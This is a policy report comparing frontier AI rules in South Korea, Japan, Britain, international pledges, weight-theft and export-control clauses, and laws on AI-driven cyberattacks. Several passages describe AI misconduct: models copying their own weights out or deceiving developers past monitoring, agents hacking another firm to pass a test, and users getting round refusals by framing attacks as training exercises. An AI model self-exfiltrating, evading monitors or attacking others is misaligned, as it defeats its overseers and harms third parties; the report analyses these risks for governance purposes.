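The penalties are also small. If a company neglects its safety duties, the ministry can investigate and order it to stop or correct the violation. Ignoring the order can bring a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The EU's €15 million figure is hundreds of times higher. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

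Starting with light duties can be justified because Korea has companies trying to catch up with the frontier, and heavy duties could discourage them before they build anything dangerous. The ministry can also learn from the first reports before it makes the rules stricter. But a foreign frontier developer would have little financial reason to fear the fine, so the law's effect would depend on how much the company wants to keep good relations with the government.

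### Japan

In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed an act on promoting the research, development and use of AI, which took full effect that September. The act created an AI strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and required the government to write a national AI plan.

The act warns that improper use of AI could assist crime, leak personal information or infringe copyright. It does not define frontier AI or set a compute threshold. Companies must cooperate with government measures, but the act has no penalty for refusing. If an AI system violates people's rights, the government can study the case and give the company guidance or advice.

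The voluntary AI Guidelines for Business, which the government updated to version 1.2 in March 2026, contain more detailed recommendations. Officials can revise such guidelines every year without going back to parliament. This approach works best where companies value their relationship with a ministry. It gives Japan little leverage over a foreign developer that releases a dangerous model and rejects official advice.

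### Britain

Britain has no general AI statute. Under a 2023 white paper, existing regulators apply five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, within their own fields. For example, a medical regulator can act on an unsafe diagnostic tool, but no regulator is responsible for supervising frontier models as such.

In October 2023 the British government published voluntary guidance called *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*. It describes nine sets of practices, including tests for dangerous capabilities and the protection of model weights. In July 2024 a new government promised legislation on the most powerful models, but by December 2026 it had not introduced a bill and was prioritising a proposed international compact.

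Britain's main contribution is technical expertise. The UK AI Security Institute's first trends report, published in December 2025, drew on research into more than 30 frontier systems. Such expertise is less common than legislation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that more than half had relatively stable arrangements for AI laws, policies and ethical rules, while fewer than 40 per cent had them for red-teaming, system evaluation and safety audits.

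The institute tests models by agreement with their developers. If it found that a new model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it could warn the developer and ministers but, unlike the Commission, could not stop the release.

| | Main instrument | Compute threshold | Maximum penalty for frontier safety failures | Level of codification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable duty |
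| South Korea | AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus two other conditions | 30 million won for ignoring an order | Enforceable duty |
| Japan | AI promotion act | None | None | Named, in general terms |
| Britain | Voluntary guidance of 2023 | None | None | Defined |

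## International declarations and company pledges

Britain has no AI statute, but it hosted the first summit on AI safety in November 2023. Governments have issued joint statements at three more summits since then, and companies have made promises, usually at a government's request. None of these texts carries a penalty. As of June 2026, the only treaty on AI had one party and was not in force.

### Which risks the texts cover

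Seven American companies made eight promises to the White House in July 2023, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), covers much of what later documents repeat:

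- Weight theft: companies would limit access to unreleased weights to staff who need it, look for insider threats, and store the weights in a secure environment.
- Cyberattacks: they would test whether a model could help people find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.
- Synthetic media: they would develop watermarks or provenance records for AI-made sound and pictures, and tools to check whether their own systems had made a particular item.

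The last promise does not cover text or mention elections, which technology companies addressed in a separate accord in 2024. The promises about particular models apply only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else on the market in mid-2023, so companies made no promise about the weights of a new model that only matched GPT-4.

The G7 group of rich democracies issued a code of conduct for AI developers later in 2023, as part of a process that Japan had started at its Hiroshima summit. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets out eleven voluntary actions. It takes whole phrases from the White House text, including "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" in the passage on cyberattacks, and keeps the call for watermarks or provenance records.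 Its additions include a call for protection against unauthorised access to weights as well as unsanctioned release, and the listing of disinformation among the threats to democratic values.

The summit declarations are much less specific. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They said they were especially concerned about frontier AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about its potential to amplify disinformation. The declaration also refers to "deceptive content", but not to model weights.

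The statement governments issued in Paris in February 2025 was mostly about access, jobs, energy and development. In it, they promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" but did not mention the other two risks (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). According to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025), 58 countries signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

A year later, both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which covers none of the three risks. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and lists 87 countries and two international bodies as endorsers. TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) said it stopped short of concrete commitments. Companies also made commitments at the summit, but the one described in Global Government Forum's *Declaration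 on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) concerns evidence of how people use AI.

| Text | Weight theft | Cyberattacks carried out by AI | Synthetic media and elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Tied to a duty | Tied to a duty to test | Tied to a duty to mark content; no mention of elections |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Defined | Defined | Defined, with advice to mark AI-made content; disinformation named as a threat to democratic values; no mention of elections |
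| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Absent | Named | Named, as disinformation and deceptive content |
| Seoul company pledge, 2024 | Tied to a duty | Absent | Tied to a duty to mark content; no mention of elections |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Absent | Absent | Tied to a duty on states, not in force in June 2026 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Absent | Absent | Named, as information integrity |
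| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The declarations became vaguer as more countries signed them, partly because few countries have developers whose model weights are worth stealing, while nearly all want affordable access to AI. But the host's priorities probably mattered as much as the number of signatories. Britain called its meeting a safety summit and persuaded China and the United States to endorse a text on catastrophic harm, while India called its own an impact summit and focused the declaration on access and growth.

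### How the Seoul pledge works

The most demanding promises came from companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Google, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI. Others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company promises to take these steps:

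1. Assess the risks of a model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. The company must explain how it chose them and give examples, and it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one.
3. Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing the model's behaviour or securing its unreleased weights.
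4. Continue developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguard can achieve this, the company must not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Publish all this in a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris, and report publicly on how it is carrying the framework out.

Suppose an AI company sets its threshold at a model that can break into a power company's network without human help, and tests show that its new model can do this. The company trains the model to refuse such requests, but testers get around the refusals by presenting the attack as a training exercise. The company then limits access to a few vetted customers. It has promised not to release the model if it still judges the risk to be above its threshold. If it also cannot protect the weights from thieves, who could run the model without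 safeguards, it may have to stop developing the model.

The company itself chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides how much risk remains. The pledge does not define "severe risks" or list any, so a company could leave cyberattacks out of its framework.

At the AI Seoul Summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a general declaration, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers from 27 nations then agreed to develop shared thresholds for frontier AI, including for help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains such thresholds.

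### What checks of compliance have found

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that governments and ten AI companies discussed safety tests of new models at Bletchley Park. Four major developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has since studied many frontier systems.

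The Seoul pledge has led companies to publish safety policies. The evaluation group METR compared these in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they require stronger security for model weights as capabilities become more dangerous. They also set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards are inadequate. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies with new or updated plans in 2025, fewer than the sixteen that had promised one at Seoul, but their count would leave out any company that published a plan in 2024 and didn't change it.

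The thresholds in these plans are hard for outsiders to check. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that Anthropic had not explained how it defined its thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic said it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and it shared its list of worrying capabilities only with selected organisations, such as the government's AI safety institute. Another framework in the review has two levels, "High" and "Critical", and describes in words what a model at each level might help someone do.

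It is unclear whether Anthropic's secrecy breaches the pledge. The pledge allows a company to withhold information whose publication would increase risk, and a detailed list of dangerous biological capabilities might help an attacker. But it also calls on the company to explain how it chose its thresholds, which should usually be possible without publishing the list.

Monitoring of the Hiroshima code depends on companies' own accounts. The OECD runs a seven-section survey that it expects an organisation to complete in three to four hours. Twenty organisations in ten countries took part in a 2024 pilot, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. Outsiders can compare the answers, but a company can skip the survey without penalty. After assessing the readiness of 24 countries, Qiao and colleagues called for coordinated checks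 that would let outsiders compare safety commitments and track whether companies keep them.

### The Chinese pledge of December 2024

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, signed AI safety commitments in December 2024 through a national industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, disclose more about their models, and research frontier risks.

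Much of the Chinese companies' pledge resembles the White House and Seoul pledges. The main difference is that the Chinese companies did not promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk, publish frameworks based on them, or stop work on a model that crossed one. Their promise to secure infrastructure would help protect weights stored on a company's servers, but it is less specific than the American promise to restrict access and watch for insider threats.

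The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, plays a central role in such commitments, according to AI Safety in China. In November 2025 it published tests of fifteen open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (by then called Z.AI). In one set of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. CAICT rated two of the models high risk and nine medium risk.

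These results did not put any company in breach of the Chinese pledge, because the pledge sets no limit on what a model may do. The Seoul pledge would at least require a signatory to decide whether such a risk was intolerable and explain its decision. However, a state-backed institute published test results for the Chinese companies' models, which is a stronger outside check than the Hiroshima survey.

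### A treaty with one party

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The treaty places duties on governments, which must then adopt laws or other measures for companies and public bodies.

Two articles of the Council of Europe (2024) convention bear on synthetic media. Article 5 requires states to adopt measures that seek to stop people using AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes, and to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. Article 8 requires suitable transparency rules, including rules on identifying AI-generated content, and a state could comply by passing a labelling law. The convention has no specific clause on model weights or cyberattacks, although it suggests security requirements as one way to make AI more reliable.

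The treaty has broad exceptions. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For private companies, a state can apply the treaty's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures".

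The EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members (Eunews, 2024). In June the Council of Europe still listed the EU as the only party, so at least four more ratifications were needed. At least three of those had to come from members, because the EU is not one. Albania signed in June (Dutch government treaty database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*), but signatures do not count towards the total. Once the convention is in force, each party must report on its measures within two years of joining. The convention provides for a conference of the parties to review progress, but not for fines.

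### New forums in 2026

The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The countries that signed the Paris statement had backed both. The panel prepared a preliminary report for the first dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026. The panel assesses evidence for governments but does not prescribe policy, so a report on the theft of model weights, for example, could strengthen the case for a rule but not create one.

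Later in July, China and other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It is to be an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the 29 signatories.

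Fortune (2026) described the organisation as a perceived response to the United States. At the conference after the signing, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and access to a Chinese weather-warning tool for 30 countries. These offers address unequal access to AI, as the New Delhi declaration does, but none of the three risks.

Britain returned to AI safety on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact". Britain plans to pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and the United States. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*.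 Independent checks would address the main weakness of the Seoul pledge if the checkers could see a company's unpublished evidence. The compact was still a proposal in December.

### Are declarations empty?

The sceptics have plenty of evidence. Ministers promised shared thresholds in 2024, and the next two summits produced none. Even when a president takes up a pledge, the effect may not last. In 2023, the companies promised to help people recognise AI-made content. Three months later, President Biden made this government policy in the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (AGORA), which President Trump revoked in 2025. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report for the Seoul summit, welcomed the companies' pledge but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" (Tech Monitor, 2024).

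California's SB 53 is the best evidence that wording from company pledges carries over into law. In 2023, companies promised the White House that they would protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights", and the Seoul pledge repeats those words. SB 53, enacted sixteen months after Seoul, requires large developers to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights". The word "unreleased" spares companies that publish their weights for anyone to download. Other parts of the Seoul pledge also have counterparts in the statute.

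| Subject | Seoul pledge, May 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one on severe risks | Publish one on catastrophic risks and comply with it |
| Thresholds | Set them for intolerable risk and explain the choice | Describe those used to identify dangerous capabilities |
| Weights | Explain security controls for unreleased weights | Describe security for unreleased weights |
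| Outsiders | Explain their role, if any, in assessing risks | Describe the use of outside assessors |
| Unmanageable risk | Do not develop or deploy the model | No general duty to stop |
| AI-made content | Help users recognise it | No provision |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |

Legislators may have copied the similar wording from the pledge, or they may have taken the ideas from the companies' own frameworks, which the pledge had helped to produce. The pledge also made the law easier to accept, since many of the companies the law covers had already agreed to do much of what it requires.

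The strongest promise companies made in Seoul was not to release a model whose risks they cannot control. SB 53 does not require this, though it does require a company to describe its thresholds and safeguards. If a large developer writes the promise into its own framework, the state can enforce it, but the developer can later remove it. The EU's Code of Practice is closer to the Seoul promise because its signatories may not proceed as planned while a systemic risk remains unacceptable.

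Pledges seem most useful to legislators when they describe a specific practice that companies have already accepted. A lawmaker can turn "secure unreleased model weights" into a duty with little redrafting. The Paris promise to keep addressing risks to information integrity would be much harder to use because it does not specify who should do what.

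## Theft and transfer of model weights

The companies' promise to protect unreleased weights has become law in California, and New York and Illinois have passed the same requirement. The EU has its own security duty. These rules protect weights against theft, while export controls restrict what developers may voluntarily transfer to foreigners. China has begun to apply export controls to AI models, and the United States briefly did so in June 2026.

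### Five ways a model can spread

Weight theft means copying a developer's secret weights without permission. The developer still has the originals, so it may not notice the theft for a long time.

A model or its abilities can also spread through imitation, open release, export and self-copying.

| Event | Example | Do the weights leave the developer? | Has the developer agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
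| Theft | An engineer copies the weights to a private drive and sells them | Yes | No |
| Imitation | A rival asks a chatbot millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers | No | Usually not |
| Open release | The developer posts the weights online for anyone to download | Yes | Yes |
| Export | The developer sells a copy to a foreign bank, which runs it on its own servers | Yes | Yes |
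| Self-copying | An AI agent sends its own weights to a rented server | Yes | No |

A duty to guard weights does nothing about a developer that gives them away, and an export licence does not stop a hacker.

### The clause in three American states

One of the ten topics in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires is how a large developer will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by "internal or external parties", according to the text in AGORA. The main terms work as follows:

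- "Unreleased" leaves out weights that the developer has published. The act does not define the word, but it presumably still covers a model that customers can use only through a website, because they never receive a copy of the weights.
- "Modification" covers sabotage. An intruder might secretly retrain a model so that it writes insecure code, without taking a copy.
- "Internal or external parties" covers employees as well as hackers.

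The act does not specify how secure the weights must be. If a developer promises in its framework only to store them on password-protected servers, and a spy agency breaks in, the developer has still kept its promise as long as the servers had passwords.

A developer's assessment of catastrophic risk can also cover theft, because SB 53 defines that risk to include risks from a developer's "storage" of a model. For example, if a company kept a model that can help design biological weapons on a poorly guarded server, the risk that a terrorist group would steal and use the model could count as catastrophic, even if the company never released it.

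The incident-reporting clause is much narrower. Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration (copying them out), is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign government stole a developer's best model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this clause until someone was hurt as a result. If the thieves used the model a year later to disable a hospital's computers and a patient died, the developer would have 15 days from discovering this to tell the state. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger would not cover the theft before anyone was hurt, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

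New York and Illinois use the same ten framework topics, though New York requires the developer to describe its approach "in detail". Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* summarises the Illinois act as requiring safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. The two states differ from California mainly in who checks compliance. In Illinois, an independent auditor will examine each year whether a large developer has followed its own security practices. New York's new AI office can consider further reporting requirements, which could include reporting thefts that have not yet injured anyone.

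### The EU's duty and the Code's security goal

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for models with systemic risk and their physical infrastructure. The article does not mention weights, but the Act's preamble lists securing them as one way to comply. The preamble also includes model theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised releases among the dangers to consider.

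The EU's Code of Practice sets out a procedure for providing "adequate" security. A signatory first sets a security goal that specifies which kinds of attacker its defences should withstand. These must include insiders, non-state outside attackers and any others the company expects, given what its models can do now or may soon do. The company then adopts measures to meet the goal. The Code's list includes keeping a register of the devices and places that hold weights, encrypting stored weights, restricting staff access and running models in isolated environments. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

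This protection lasts until the company publishes or securely deletes the weights. The Code exempts a model less capable than one already available for download, since stealing it would add little to the danger.

The Code does not expressly require a company to withstand a foreign intelligence service. But a company with one of the world's most capable models would struggle to argue that it did not expect such services to be interested in its weights.

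The Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody has been injured. It gives the exfiltration of weights as an example of such a breach.

| | Who must act | What they must do | From when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Large frontier developers | Describe their own practices for securing unreleased weights, and follow them | January 2026 | Attorney general, without routine audits |
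| New York | Large frontier developers | Same, "in detail" | January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general |
| Illinois | Large frontier developers | Same as California | Act in force January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Independent auditor every year; attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Ensure adequate protection of the model and its infrastructure | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | AI Office |
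| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with such models | Set a security goal and adopt measures to meet it | On signing | AI Office |

The state acts and Article 55 of the EU AI Act impose enforceable duties concerning weight theft, while NIST's Generative AI Profile and China's AI Safety Governance Framework only mention the risk. The EU's duty is the strongest because the Commission can find a company's security inadequate even if the company has kept all its promises.

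### An American export rule that nobody enforced

The Biden administration tried to control model weights through export law. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

The US AI Diffusion Rule added an entry, 4E091, to the government's list of controlled goods and technologies. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the entry covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose weights the developer had not published. The rule also gave American cloud companies guidance on a possible way around the control, in which a foreign company's American subsidiary has a model trained in the United States and then receives the weights. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, the control also extends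 to some weights produced outside the United States.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, formally repealed the rule only on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal removed entry 4E091.

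The government therefore never enforced the clause on weights during the 22 months it was in the regulations. The clause looked like one of the strongest of its kind in the world, and anyone counting American clauses on weights in 2025 could have included it.

The rule that replaced it focuses on chips. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The aim is to stop those companies from training advanced models with American chips.

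### The Commerce Department's letters to Anthropic

In a letter on 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or giving any foreign national access to them. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Dawn carried the Reuters report as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

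The order even covered foreign employees working at Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department then relaxed the order in two steps:

- 26 June: it lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as reporting "significant progress" in talks with the company.
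- 30 June: it dropped the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Public reports traced the order to a way around the models' safeguards that would have let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The letters had little to do with weight theft. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two breaks with the department's past practice. The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and it had told companies in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export.

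A user who asks a model enough questions can train an imitation of it, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this an unconvincing argument the department could make for treating remote access as a transfer. Export rules let a company give foreign nationals in the United States the machine-readable version of a program without treating it as an export, even though an expert might laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of imitating a model should be treated more strictly. The essay concludes that the order's legal basis was uncertain, but that giving someone the weights probably would count as releasing technology.

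An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) described the order as what appeared to be a significant new use of export powers. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

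The United States thus has no general export clause on weights, but the department can still order a single company by letter not to export them. A letter barring a developer from shipping weights to a foreign customer would probably have a stronger legal basis than the order of 12 June.

### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. In the same announcement, they required exporters of those technologies to start registering immediately.

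The registration duty is already in force. Under MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), an exporter must register on a ministry website before any of the following:

- transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad;
- licensing Chinese technology for use abroad;
- a change that puts the technology's owner or controller in foreign hands;
- any other export that the ministry tells it to register.

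Under the announcement, the exporter must give details of both parties, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price before an export, but does not have to wait for approval. The duty also covers exports already under way and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. The third trigger could apply to a foreign takeover of a Chinese AI company even if its weights never left Beijing. Companies have to work out for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

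The catalogue was a draft, open for comment until 15 November. It covered technologies from model weights to AI chip designs, according to *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs* (Stan, 2026). The ministries proposed to prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and to restrict the export of the other 26.

The commerce ministry's spokesperson said most entries had specific technical thresholds. For one solar technology, the threshold is a production line that can make at least 30,000 tonnes of polysilicon a year. For AI, DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the targets by their rank among other models. Unlike the threshold of 10^26 operations in American law, a threshold based on rank could stop covering a model because competitors had overtaken it. A developer also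 could not be sure of a model's rank before training it.

The draft would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would prohibit exporting technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities.

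The ministry's spokesperson explained how the final catalogue would treat the usual ways of offering a restricted model abroad:

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a programming interface | Not an export of the model |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| Installed locally abroad | Export that needs a licence |
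| Installed in the developer's own cloud abroad | Export that may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Published as open source | Export that qualifies for an automatic licence |

China and the US Commerce Department therefore took opposite positions on remote access within four months of each other. China's draft covers a Chinese company that sends a powerful model to a foreign customer's servers, but not a foreigner who only queries the model. The exception for lightweight versions fits this distinction less well, because a model that runs on a phone normally has its weights stored there. The ministry may have exempted these versions because they are usually much less capable.

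### Imitation, open release and self-copying

The existing clauses are least likely to cover imitation, in which a rival trains a model on a chatbot's answers. The rival's model has different weights, so no "transfer" or "exfiltration" of the original ones has occurred. The Californian wording therefore does not apply, and China's draft leaves out access through a programming interface. The EU's duty to protect "the model" could arguably cover an attacker who reconstructs weights through the public interface, but it is a poor fit for a customer who only collects answers. Imitation can still matter commercially. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted its models' capabilities this way. Developers can ban the practice in their terms of service and close suspicious accounts, but none of these clauses requires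 them to.

The clauses deliberately exclude open release. California protects only "unreleased" weights, the abandoned American export rule covered only unpublished ones, and the EU's Code stops requiring security measures once a company has published the weights. China's announcement excludes technology that is already public. But an employee who posts secret weights online without the developer's permission has made an unauthorised transfer by an internal party under SB 53.

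Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) in July that China might eventually judge the most capable models too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". The October draft does not go that far. It offers automatic licences for open-source releases, which mostly lets companies publish for now but leaves the government a point at which it could intervene later.

Self-copying is harder to classify because it is unclear whether a model counts as an "internal party" under California's security clause, which seems to have been written with people in mind. The clause on incidents does not specify who does the copying, so it could cover a model that exfiltrated its own weights, but only if someone died or was injured. If the model deceived the developer to get past its monitoring, the developer may have to report before anyone is hurt, because SB 53 treats such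 deception as an incident when it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A Californian developer might therefore have to report a model that used deception to copy itself to an outside server, but not a spy's theft of the same weights.

The EU's Code lists self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself elsewhere, among the insider threats that signatories must guard against and the breaches they must report within five days. Restricting access and watching for unusual transfers help against both a dishonest employee and a model trying to copy itself.

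### Does ordinary law already cover theft?

One objection to special clauses on weights is that stealing them is already illegal. In the United States, a hacker who copies weights from a company's server can violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Economic Espionage Act makes stealing trade secrets a crime, with up to 15 years in prison if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. The developer can also sue the thief under trade-secret law. Developers already have a strong commercial reason to guard a product that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make, so adding a legal duty to guard it might only add paperwork.

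Laws against stealing model weights target the thief, and a foreign intelligence officer is unlikely ever to appear in an American court. They do not require the developer to secure its weights. Trade-secret law comes closest, because it protects only information that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. A careless developer may lose its right to sue, but the public has no claim against it.

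Commercial incentives are also weaker than they look, because much of the harm from a theft could fall on other people. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and the public $20 billion, and $50 million of extra security would cut the chance of theft by two percentage points. That security would save the developer an expected $20 million and the public an expected $400 million. A purely commercial developer would not spend $50 million to save $20 million, although society would gain from the spending.

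This argument supports requiring developers to meet some standard of security, which the American state acts don't do. In California, the developer could leave the extra $50 million of protection out of its framework and still comply with the act. Under Article 55, the Commission could find the developer's security inadequate and impose a fine. For a large company, the fine could far exceed the cost of the extra security, so the security would be worth buying if the company thought it had a reasonable chance of being caught.

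## Cyberattacks carried out by AI

Hackers could steal a model's weights to run it without the developer's safeguards. They can also misuse a model through the developer's service, as a state-backed group did with Anthropic's Claude in 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company during a test without being told to. Laws and drafts differ on whether they cover such cases, partly because they treat the human's role in an attack differently.

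### Tool, directed agent or unintended attack

AI can play three roles in a cyberattack:

- Tool use: a criminal asks a chatbot to write a convincing phishing email, then sends it and exploits the stolen passwords without further help.
- Directed attack: a spy agency gives an agent a list of companies, and the agent does most of the work of breaking in while its operators approve the main steps.
- Unintended attack: a company asks an agent to pass a test, and the agent breaks into another firm's computers to get the answers.

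When someone uses AI as a tool in a cyberattack or directs an AI agent to carry one out, that person intends the crime, so prosecutors can charge them under ordinary hacking laws. If an agent carries out an attack that nobody intended, the company running it may have been careless, but carelessness is not normally enough for a hacking conviction.

### What each clause covers

| Clause | Tool use | Directed attack | Unintended attack | Level of codification |
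|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts | No | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Enforceable duty, but not yet in force in New York and Illinois |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, as cyber offence | Yes, as cyber offence | Yes, as loss of control | Duty on signatories, backed by Article 55 |
| Executive Order 14409, testing of models | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Named; voluntary for developers |
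| Executive Order 14409, prosecutions | Yes | Yes | No | Priority for enforcing existing crimes |
| China's draft export catalogue | Indirectly | Indirectly | No | Enforceable duty, proposed |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress | No | Unclear | Yes, outside structured testing | Enforceable duty, proposed |

Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The act does not define a cyberattack or specify whose oversight matters. On a plain reading, an attack falls outside the clause even if the only person supervising the model is the attacker. Suppose two gangs use the same agent to shut down a hospital network, causing equal harm. If one gang approves each step and the other starts the agent and leaves it unsupervised, only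 the second attack fits the clause.

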